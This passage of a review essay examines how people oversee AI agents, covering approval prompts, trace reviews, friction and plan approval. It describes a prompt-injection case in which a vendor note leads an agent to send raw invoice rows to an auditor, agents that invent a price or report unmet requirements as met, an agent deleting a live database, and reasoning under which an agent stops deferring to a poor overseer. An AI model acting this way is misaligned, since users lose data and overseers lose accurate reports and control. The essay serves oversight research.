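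Participants' rules automatically allowed few of the overstepping actions. Participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when prompted.

It is not clear why they said yes more often than the other groups. Selection may explain part of the difference in the "approved when asked" column, since the most cautious people could choose "never" and then had no prompts to refuse. But this can't explain the difference in the last column, which includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Approval fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because this group saw far fewer prompts than the people who approved everything. Writing the rules may have made participants feel they had already dealt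 with the risk, though the experiment did not test this. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

Both actions that involved private information overstepped, so a firmer rule of "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 rule writers chose it. If everybody had, it would have stopped 36 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead, or about a quarter. But participants couldn't have known in advance that both actions would overstep, and a blanket "never" for spending or deleting would have blocked actions that the task required. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might make people more willing to commit to a rule.

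### Letting the agent work without letting it finish

Zhong and colleagues propose a default that avoids some of the drawbacks of both consent and veto. Their system, YoloFS, lets an agent change files freely but holds the changes in a separate store. The agent sees the changed files and can keep working, but the real files stay the same until the user accepts the changes, which the agent cannot do itself. An overseer who goes to lunch therefore doesn't lose the folder or an hour of the agent's work.

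Holding back changes does not protect secrets, because once an agent has read a password, the user can't undo that. The system therefore requires the user's consent for access to sensitive files and blocks the agent until the user answers. Holding back changes also doesn't cover actions outside the file system, such as sending an email or making a payment.

Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the harmful changes stayed in the store, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without the system and needed less user input. These results mainly measure how well agents correct themselves. They don't show how carefully a person would review a long list of changes at the end of the day, when a single command accepts them all.

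### What silence says about an action

Under veto, an agent treats the absence of an objection as permission. How much reassurance that gives depends on how often the overseer would have objected to a harmful action. Let b be the share of actions that are harmful, h the share of harmful actions that she stops and f the share of acceptable ones that she stops. The chance that an action is harmful, given that she did not stop it, is

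b(1 − h) ÷ [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are harmful, and the overseer stops 13.6% of these, as Anthropic's testers did, and 1% of the acceptable ones. An action she doesn't stop then has about an 8.8% chance of being harmful, only slightly below the original 10%. The table compares her with other overseers. Apart from the 13.6% and the 5% that testers reached late in a session, the inputs are illustrative.

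| Overseer | Harmful actions stopped | Acceptable actions stopped | Chance of harm if she doesn't object | Chance of harm if she objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the average tester | 13.6% | 1% | 8.8% | 60% |
| Like a tester late in a session | 5% | 1% | 9.6% | 36% |
| Attentive | 90% | 1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| Attentive, but away half the time | 45% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 91% |

Even a poor overseer rarely objects to an acceptable action, so her objection is strong evidence that something is wrong. Her silence is strong evidence that the action is acceptable only if she is present and paying attention. The testers' figure comes from prompts they had to answer, so a reflexive "yes" is no more reassuring than silence. Under veto, people might stop even fewer harmful actions, because some would not see the announcement in time.

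*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests turning a series of approvals into a standing rule to save users from repeated prompts. This calls for caution, because users may have approved the actions without reading the prompts. Suppose an overseer like the average tester approves ten actions of the same kind, which are either all harmful or all acceptable. If she had a fresh chance of noticing the harm each time, the probability that the actions are harmful would fall from 10% to about 3%. But if she never reads prompts of that kind, ten approvals are no better evidence than one that the actions are acceptable.

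### Why an agent might stop asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same problem from the agent's side. In its mathematical model, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is uncertain how much the person would value a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Switching the robot off has a value of zero for both.

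If the person always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, since being switched off means the action would have done harm.

The value of waiting depends on the overseer. If an action is worth $10 when acceptable and loses $50 when harmful, and the chance of harm is 10%, acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = $4 on average. Waiting is worth $9 with a perfect overseer, who stops every harmful action and nothing else. It is worth $8.41 with the attentive overseer in the table, and $4.59 with one like the average tester, only 59 cents more than acting at once.

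The model assumes that waiting costs nothing. If each request cost even $1 in delay, an agent trying to do its best for the average tester would stop asking. If an overseer refused 13.6% of all actions at random, waiting would be worth only $3.46, so the agent would do better to ignore her even if asking were free.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. The robot's incentive to leave the decision to a person weakens as the person makes more mistakes, and as the robot becomes more certain of what the person wants. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. An adult who approves everything by habit gives the agent almost as little information as the toddler would about whether it should go ahead.

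When today's coding agents ask for approval, it usually isn't because they have made a calculation like this. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program around the model enforces the approval prompt, so the overseer keeps her veto even if she has used it badly. That is a good reason to keep the default outside the agent's control.

The game also assumes that the overseer always sees the proposal, so not pressing the switch is a decision. In practice, she may be away. Under consent, a real agent can tell whether she approved or didn't answer, but not whether she thought before approving. Under veto, an expired countdown could mean either that she agreed or that she never saw the message. If the log recorded actions taken after an expired countdown as "unanswered" instead of "approved", she would at least know which ones to check when she got back.

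## What should the overseer see when asked to decide?

An overseer can read an approval prompt carefully and still approve a harmful action, because the prompt may leave out what makes the action harmful. Hossain and colleagues designed their experiment on approval prompts around this problem. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions. It copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

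Nothing in the request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, the overseer has to know that the file contains raw rows and remember that she asked for totals. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, the overseer can see the problem in the request itself.

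### Four prompts for the same request

The first two of the four prompts in the experiment would not show where the contents of `report.csv` came from. The third would, because its log has an entry showing that the agent selected raw rows, but the overseer has to find that entry and connect it to the attachment.

The fourth prompt quotes the user's restriction at the top and shows the file's history beside the transfer details. Just above the buttons is a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. The overseer can check this statement by opening the log entries behind it, but the prompt leaves her to judge whether sending the file would break the user's rule.

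Participants made 240 decisions with each prompt, 960 in all. The table adds comprehension, time and workload to the approval rates given earlier.

| Approval prompt | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
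| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 to 39 as the prompts added facts, then to 29 when the last prompt rearranged them. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the rearrangement lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the rearrangement may have had no effect on unsafe approvals. The evidence that it saved time is slightly stronger, with people deciding about 5.4 seconds faster than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11.0).

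The large effect of information is partly a result of the study's design. Two thirds of the harmful proposals were cumulative violations, and the first two prompts didn't show the history needed to detect them. Overseers who approved these proposals after seeing only those prompts had no way of seeing the problem, so reluctance to intervene can't explain their approvals.

Even with the fourth prompt, people approved 7 of 40 local violations, which they could have recognised from the request alone. They also approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, as many as people with the log did. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too compressed for such cases, and propose a diagram of where the file came from.

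The fullest prompt also took twice as long to answer as the shortest, and people refused about six more acceptable proposals in every 100. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common harm is. Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 proposals, one of them harmful, and that, as before, a needless stop costs $5 and a harmful action costs $1,000. Switching from the shortest prompt to the fullest would prevent an average of $308 in losses from harm, but it would add 58 needless refusals, costing $291, and more than four and a half hours of reading. If ten of the 1,000 proposals were harmful, the switch would prevent about $3,080 in losses, with about the same added refusals and reading time. Real overseers would probably refuse less often when harm is rare, so these figures are rough, but they suggest saving the fullest prompts for actions that are more likely to do harm or would do more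 of it.

### Where the summary comes from

The experiment assumed that the statement above the buttons was correct. In practice, software has to work out where a file's contents came from, and the overseer has to rely on the result. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's operations and tracks which files each new file draws on. The monitor never uses the agent's own description of its actions.

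In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 acceptable actions. It found 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had complete records, but only 51 when it had partial ones. Any violation it misses would reach the overseer with a tidy summary that mentions nothing suspicious. Hossain and colleagues warn that this could create the automation bias they were trying to prevent, and say that the next study should show people deliberately wrong summaries. They also designed the monitor to report missing evidence as missing, so that an overseer doesn't mistake a gap in the records for a clean result.

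Showing the agent's exact command is more reliable, but the overseer may learn very little from it, as in the `cargo build` example from Zhong and colleagues.

An approach that takes less work is to label each of the agent's tools by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether a language model could do this from the tools' names and descriptions. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model agreed with human reviewers on the main action 90% of the time, but on the full set of actions only 69%. The labels also describe only what a tool can do in general, so they don't show the overseer what it is about to do. For example, "sends information" would be an accurate label for a tool sending `report.csv`, but it would not reveal that the file held the wrong information.

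### Reviewing a long record of the agent's work

Many overseers decide whether to accept the result after the agent has finished, rather than approving each step. To help them, agents usually provide a trace, a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people find errors using the traces in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system for supervising an agent that browses the web. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

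In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the trace's report that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

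A few participants had doubts but did not act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust the agent anyway. This looks more like reluctance to intervene than a failure to notice, though the stakes were low and checking would have taken some effort.

The second study compared three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

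People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it makes the general approach easy to follow but hides how the agent carried out each step. Looking up the aquarium's prices and comparing the totals is a sensible approach, but it gives the wrong answer if the agent invented one of the prices.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and tested this design with 12 new participants. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new design, and half the answers were wrong.

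| | Ordinary trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people found an error (out of 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The rise in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48, and the published averages imply that both were on answers that were right. Participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the new design seems to have prevented two needless rejections without helping people catch more errors. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new design, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

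The change in confidence is more worrying, because with the new design people were more confident about the errors they missed than about the ones they found. Overseers who feel sure have little reason to look again, so they could be less likely to intervene later, although the study did not test that.

The checklist may have caused some of this misplaced confidence, because it showed a green tick whenever the agent's record indicated that a requirement had been met, even if the record was wrong. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the rearranged prompt than with the log. That prompt used recorded events instead of the agent's account and left the verdict to the overseer. The studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the source of the summary caused the difference, but it is a good reason not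 to let an agent mark its own requirements as met.

Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the two designs. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, so people may be less accurate with both designs outside the study.

### Showing results, or picking out decisions

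An interface can show what has changed instead of describing the agent's steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to postpone a briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a flight booking should not. The interface in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists what should change, what must stay the same, and what the applications currently show. A separate program checks the screen afterwards, so the agent can't declare its own work complete. The interface also marks which actions the user can reverse, which she can only compensate for, and which are permanent.

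This would make some errors much easier to spot. For example, an altered flight booking would appear beside an instruction not to change it. But this only works if the user thinks of the booking in advance or the interface identifies it for her.

Yang and colleagues compared their interface with an ordinary chat window in a study with 37 people. They replayed the same agent behaviour in both, so the agent's results did not differ. With the new interface, people felt more able to recover from problems and trusted the agent more. This is a mixed result for oversight, because greater trust in an agent that performed no better is useful only if people had trusted it too little before. Feeling able to recover also does not show that people would stop the right actions.

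A long task may also produce more changes than anyone will read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that pick out the few decisions a person should check and point to the evidence. For example, an agent cleaning up after a session might delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. Sun and colleagues took 100 real programming sessions, cut off each record before the user gave feedback, and tested whether language models could identify the decision the user needed to verify.

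Organising the evidence into a graph of related actions usually helped the models, but none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures for these sessions. A monitor that misses many important decisions could make oversight worse if the overseer assumes that everything it leaves out is fine. Sun and colleagues describe five cases where the method guided a user's review, but they did not test in a controlled experiment whether it leads overseers to intervene more appropriately.

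### Watching the agent at work

An overseer who watches an agent live can see the same web page as the agent, which might avoid the problem of incomplete summaries. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages that contained dark patterns. These are designs meant to manipulate visitors, such as pre-ticked consent boxes, confusingly worded questions, and claims that a product is about to sell out.

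Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others. For the supervised tasks, they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and the other showed its actions. Participants could pause the recording, or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Letting the recording play counted as approval, so approval was the default.

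The average avoidance rate across the 16 designs was about 85% with supervision and 72% when people worked alone. Tang and colleagues' results show supervision ahead in ten tasks, level at 100% in four and behind in two, although they describe it as better in 14. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could change a task's rate by around nine percentage points.

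Much of the overseers' success probably came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided the manipulation in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Overseers avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on average in those 11 tasks, but only 54% of the time in the five where the agent had left the decision to the user. People working alone did worse on those five, averaging 33%.

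Some of the improvement came from participants stopping tasks without spotting the manipulation. For example, they often stopped when the agent did not scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them, but the experiment included no harmless pages, so it could not measure how often they would stop a task needlessly. The improvement could partly reflect a greater readiness to intervene rather than better judgement.

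Supervising an agent seems to have made people less likely to notice manipulative designs. Participants reported missing one in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, where people concentrate on what the agent is doing and overlook the rest of the page. Some participants looked only at the product the agent had selected, or only at the tab it had opened. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bag, then returned to the website and realised it might be too small.

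The interface also required a lot of attention. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the panels and often missed actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues suggest putting short explanations and warnings on the web page so that the overseer doesn't have to look away. This could reduce the switching, but highlighting only what the agent has looked at might make the tunnelling worse. Showing the options the agent rejected would address the tunnelling more directly, and one participant asked for the top three choices instead of a single decision.

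### Approving plans or approving actions

The overseer could also decide before the agent has done anything. In interviews with developers, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that planning with the agent was one of four kinds of oversight, along with setting limits beforehand, monitoring the work and reviewing it afterwards. People seem more willing to object at the planning stage. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

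Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They may well do so, since plans appear less often and take longer to become routine. But the rates alone can't show this, because a plan gives people more to object to. If users objected to 3% of individual steps and rejected any plan containing a step they disliked, then the share of plans with n independent steps that they would reject is

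1 − 0.97ⁿ.

With 16 steps, this comes to about 39%. Real steps aren't independent, and a plan may have fewer of them, but the calculation shows that the whole gap could arise without anyone reading plans more carefully.

Plans may also need changing more often. A user can usually just approve or reject a request to run a test, whereas a plan can be safe and still solve the wrong problem, do more than she wanted or miss a detail she forgot to mention. In the survey of developers described earlier, misunderstood tasks were a much more common reason for intervening than risky commands. Many rejections of plans are probably corrections of this kind, and some may only mean that the user changed her mind after seeing her idea written out.

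The choices a prompt offers also affect rejection rates. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some prompts that offer only "allow" or "deny", others that let the user edit the action first, and plan reviews where the user can attach comments. If sending a plan back is the normal way to request a small change, a rejection is weak evidence that the user was alarmed. The user also loses no work by rejecting a plan, because the agent has not started carrying it out.

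To find out whether people catch danger more often in plans than in commands, Anthropic could repeat its experiment with 1,053 testers and put the dangerous step in a plan for half of them. It could then compare how often people approve dangerous and harmless plans and commands, to see whether they read plans more closely or are just more willing to ask for changes to them.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person. The results give some support to approving plans, but for a different reason: agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on plans. Those strategies did not improve people's success at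 intervening nearly as much once a problematic action became visible.

So agreeing on a plan may prevent trouble without making the overseer much better at stopping it. A plan lets her correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but it can't cover problems that neither of them knows about yet. The user in the invoice example would have approved a plan to reconcile the invoices and send the auditor the totals. The vendor's note changed the agent's behaviour only after that point. A plan to compare aquarium prices would also not have mentioned that the agent was going to invent a price.

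Interviews in the same experiment suggest that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise when a risky moment called for their judgement, as well as on which controls they had. An approved plan could help if the interface kept the conditions the user had agreed to and displayed them again before any action that might break them. In the invoice example, "summary totals only" would appear beside the request to send a file of raw rows.

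## Do forced pauses and harder approvals raise the right interventions?

An overseer can click "yes" before reading an approval prompt, even if the prompt clearly shows that the action would break the user's rule. To slow her down, designers sometimes add friction, meaning a deliberate step, delay or demand for thought before an approval. For example, if the coding agent proposed to delete the folder with the customer's data, friction could take any of these forms.

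| Friction | What happens before the deletion | How she could get past it without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The "yes" button stays inactive for 30 seconds | Read her email until it works |
| Required reason or prediction | She writes why the deletion is safe, or what the folder contains | Type "not needed" |
| Typing instead of clicking | She types the folder's name | Copy the name from the prompt |
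| Changed appearance | The prompt has a new layout or colour | Look for the "yes" button in its new place |
| Block that only a second step can lift | The deletion stays blocked until she changes a setting or calls a colleague | Turn the protection off for good |

An overseer in a hurry can get through all of these without learning what is in the folder. A question about the folder's contents is the hardest to get past without looking inside, because the answer isn't on the screen, but only if software checks her answer against the actual files.

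Friction can also increase refusals without improving anyone's judgement, because it usually makes approving harder and leaves refusing as easy as before. If getting through the extra step costs a, an overseer who approves now pays a as well as risking the loss. Refusing is worthwhile when

p > (c − a)/L.

With c = 5 and L = 1,000, friction that costs her $2 lowers the threshold from 0.5% to 0.3%. If the friction cost her more than $5, refusing would be cheaper even when she knew the action was harmless. The same $2 would lower the reluctant overseer's threshold only from 25% to 23%. Tests of friction therefore have to include refusals of acceptable actions as well as harmful ones.

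### Thinking before seeing the answer

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt snap judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such functions on people using an AI system. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested an answer and gave reasons, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

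In one forcing design, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, supposedly while the AI processed the image. The third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Participants in the comparison conditions saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
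|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think recovered some, but less than half, of the accuracy they lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. Since accuracy on all questions hardly changed, the averages imply that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, choosing correctly about 67% of the time instead of 72%. They seem to have become more sceptical of some good suggestions too. The experiment found no reliable difference between the three designs, so it doesn't establish whether committing to an answer works better than waiting.

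On average, the paper's participants rated the forcing designs only slightly lower for trust (3.72 out of 5, against 3.91) and for wanting to use them (3.62 against 3.78), and neither difference was statistically reliable. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The paper is often remembered for finding that people disliked the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this is a correlation between trusting a design more, or being keener to use it, and doing worse when the AI was wrong. That could happen under any design, because people who trust an AI more will follow more of its errors.

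The benefit may also depend on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Forcing helped both high and low scorers spot the wrong ingredient. But when the AI was wrong, only high scorers became reliably better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' rose from 3% to 6%.

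*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on work closer to overseeing an agent. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. They planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

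Before giving their final verdict, one group only clicked "Proceed". A second group chose a step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A third named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both exercises.

The paper's abstract recommends the question about assumptions as the most effective way to reduce overreliance. People who answered it accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most, a reliable difference. But in the main comparison, neither question reliably beat the plain "Proceed" button, even when the two were combined. It is safer to conclude only that the choice of question matters.

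A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It appears to show that the assumptions question made people less accurate than the button did, with an odds ratio of 0.45. But it also shows people doing better on plans with errors than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the analysis shows that people were more accurate with the assumptions question.

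The two questions also differed in how much information they gave people. A language model wrote the assumptions question for each step and supplied possible answers, whereas the what-if question came from a template. People may have done better with the assumptions question because it included something specific about the plan. That would fit the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information to the prompt.

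People rated the what-if question as more helpful, although it was associated with the most overreliance. A company that chose a type of friction based on what users liked could easily pick the wrong one.

Delays can also fail by adding too little friction or too much. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and found it a needless burden when there was too much. It also notes that people tend to match a system's pace, so very short waits can rush them into errors. A 30-second wait gives an overseer time to think, but she has little to evaluate if the prompt shows only `cargo build`.

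These experiments all tested friction on people judging a suggestion or a draft, not a live agent's request to act. The participants usually had little else to do and did not have to answer dozens of routine prompts first.

### Evidence from browser warnings

Web browsers provide much larger tests of whether people heed a prompt. When a site looks dangerous, the browser blocks the page and lets the user turn back or continue. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, observed more than 25 million of these warnings in ordinary use. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past about a third of SSL warnings, which appear when the connection might not be private, in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

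These figures suggest that users heed such warnings more often than the warnings' reputation implies. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, for instance, compares approval prompts to SSL warnings, which it says users click through without reading over 90% of the time. In the field data, behaviour varied widely with the browser and the type of warning, so ignoring them is not inevitable.

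Extra clicks explain only a little of the variation in how often people dismiss browser warnings. Chrome users could dismiss an SSL warning with one click, while Firefox users needed several. But of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks, 84% also made the third, so most had already decided to proceed by then. Firefox's malware warnings took fewer clicks to dismiss than Chrome's, yet people dismissed them less often. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) puts the effect of hiding the unsafe choice or adding steps at 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated each step is.

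Felt's team then redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. They replaced the technical language with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. A bright blue button led back to safety, and the link to continue was plain grey and hidden until the user clicked "Advanced". After Google released the new version, people heeded 62% of the warnings, up from 37%.

However, people did not understand the new warning much better. In 7,537 survey responses about the new text and four existing ones, the new text slightly improved people's grasp of where the threat came from, but overall comprehension stayed low for all five. Felt and colleagues say they failed in their main aim of creating a warning that people understand well, and they credit the rise in safe choices to a design that visibly promotes the safe option.

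In signal detection terms, the redesign probably lowered people's threshold for turning back without much improving their ability to tell a real attack from a false alarm. SSL warnings have many false alarms, because badly configured websites and Wi-Fi log-in pages can trigger them. The study counted everyone who turned back, so an unknown part of the 25-point gain came from people who abandoned a harmless site. That may be acceptable in a browser, where people often lose little by turning back. A bright "refuse" button on every agent request would probably have the same effect, and the overseer would lose more work that was acceptable.

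Evidence for friction is stronger if it shows that people make better choices, not just more cautious ones. Felt and colleagues cite a finding by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that small hurdles in software installation dialogs improved participants' decisions about what to install. A hurdle may help more if it makes people look at the information that matters. Before a deletion, for instance, the overseer might have to open the list of files instead of clicking "yes" twice.

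Repetition makes all of these designs less effective. People respond less to something that keeps appearing without consequence. This is called habituation, and it is one likely reason Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Changing a prompt's appearance is meant to make people notice it again, but Chrome's redesign was a single change, so it provides little evidence about prompts that keep changing. An overseer could get used to the variety too, especially if nearly every prompt was still harmless.

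Raw approval rates are a poor measure of habituation because they also depend on how often a browser repeats its warnings. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. The acceptance rate would be 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten), although the person made the same choices. Seeing more warnings may also have made Chrome users less attentive, but the study did not measure this.

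### A block on a dangerous drug combination

A block is the strongest kind of friction, and a hospital trial shows that it can both help and harm. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but it is much more likely to cause bleeding if the patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians still prescribed them together.

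In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe their team's trial of a block in ordering software, designed to stop clinicians from combining two drugs, one of them an antibiotic. The team randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to either the block or the usual phone calls. If a clinician in the block group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, the software displayed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". To get the order through, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

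The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times an alert would have appeared in the group that relied on pharmacists' phone calls. The ten-minute limit may overstate the block's advantage, because a pharmacist's call could have changed an order later.

The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have grown used to the alert. Or those who could easily avoid the combination may have learned to do so, in which case a larger share of the later alerts would have gone to clinicians with a good reason for ordering both drugs.

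After about six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because the block had interfered with the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. The other two got their warfarin one day and three days late. If all four were among the 52 patients whose orders set off an alert, the block disrupted necessary treatment for about one in 13 of them.

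Before the trial, the block had seemed so certain to work that the same board questioned the ethics of withholding it from the comparison group. None of the four patients came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The hospitals still went back to having a pharmacist call to discuss whether to change the prescription.

It isn't clear that the board made the right decision. Strom and Schinnar say they don't know whether the block's benefits outweighed its harms, because the trial did not establish how much bleeding it prevented. The block may look worse than it was, since the patients' records showed the four delays but could not show which bleeds had been prevented.

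The override was probably part of the problem. The critically ill patient needed the antibiotic for prevention, and the system accepted one kind of prevention as a reason to override, yet clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts in the whole study. The stern message may have persuaded some of them that no exception applied. An agent's user can often switch off a block that gets in the way, as one Cursor user did with delete protection. The clinicians could not, so their patients suffered the consequences.

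### Why friction on every action defeats itself

Friction costs something every time, but it can prevent a loss only when the action is harmful. Let b be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, r the fall in the unsafe approval rate that friction brings, and t its cost per prompt. Leaving aside needless refusals, friction is worthwhile when

b × r × L > t.

Suppose a 30-second wait lowered unsafe approvals by 16 percentage points, the fall in overreliance that Buçinca and colleagues found. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a harmful action loses $1,000, the wait saves at most 16 cents per prompt on average. It costs more than it saves if the overseer's time is worth more than $19.20 an hour, and 1,000 prompts would keep her waiting for more than eight hours. If the wait appeared only on actions with a one-in-20 chance of harm, it would save up to $8 per prompt on average.

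The sum also holds only if the benefit lasts. If friction is added to everything, the overseer gets a lot of practice at completing it without thinking, so r will probably shrink while t stays about the same. She also has more and more reason to turn it off.

The alternative is to show fewer prompts, for example by letting the agent work in a sandbox without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but says it takes a lot of work to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Safety also depends on what the sandbox lets the agent access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* traces the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems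 during development work.

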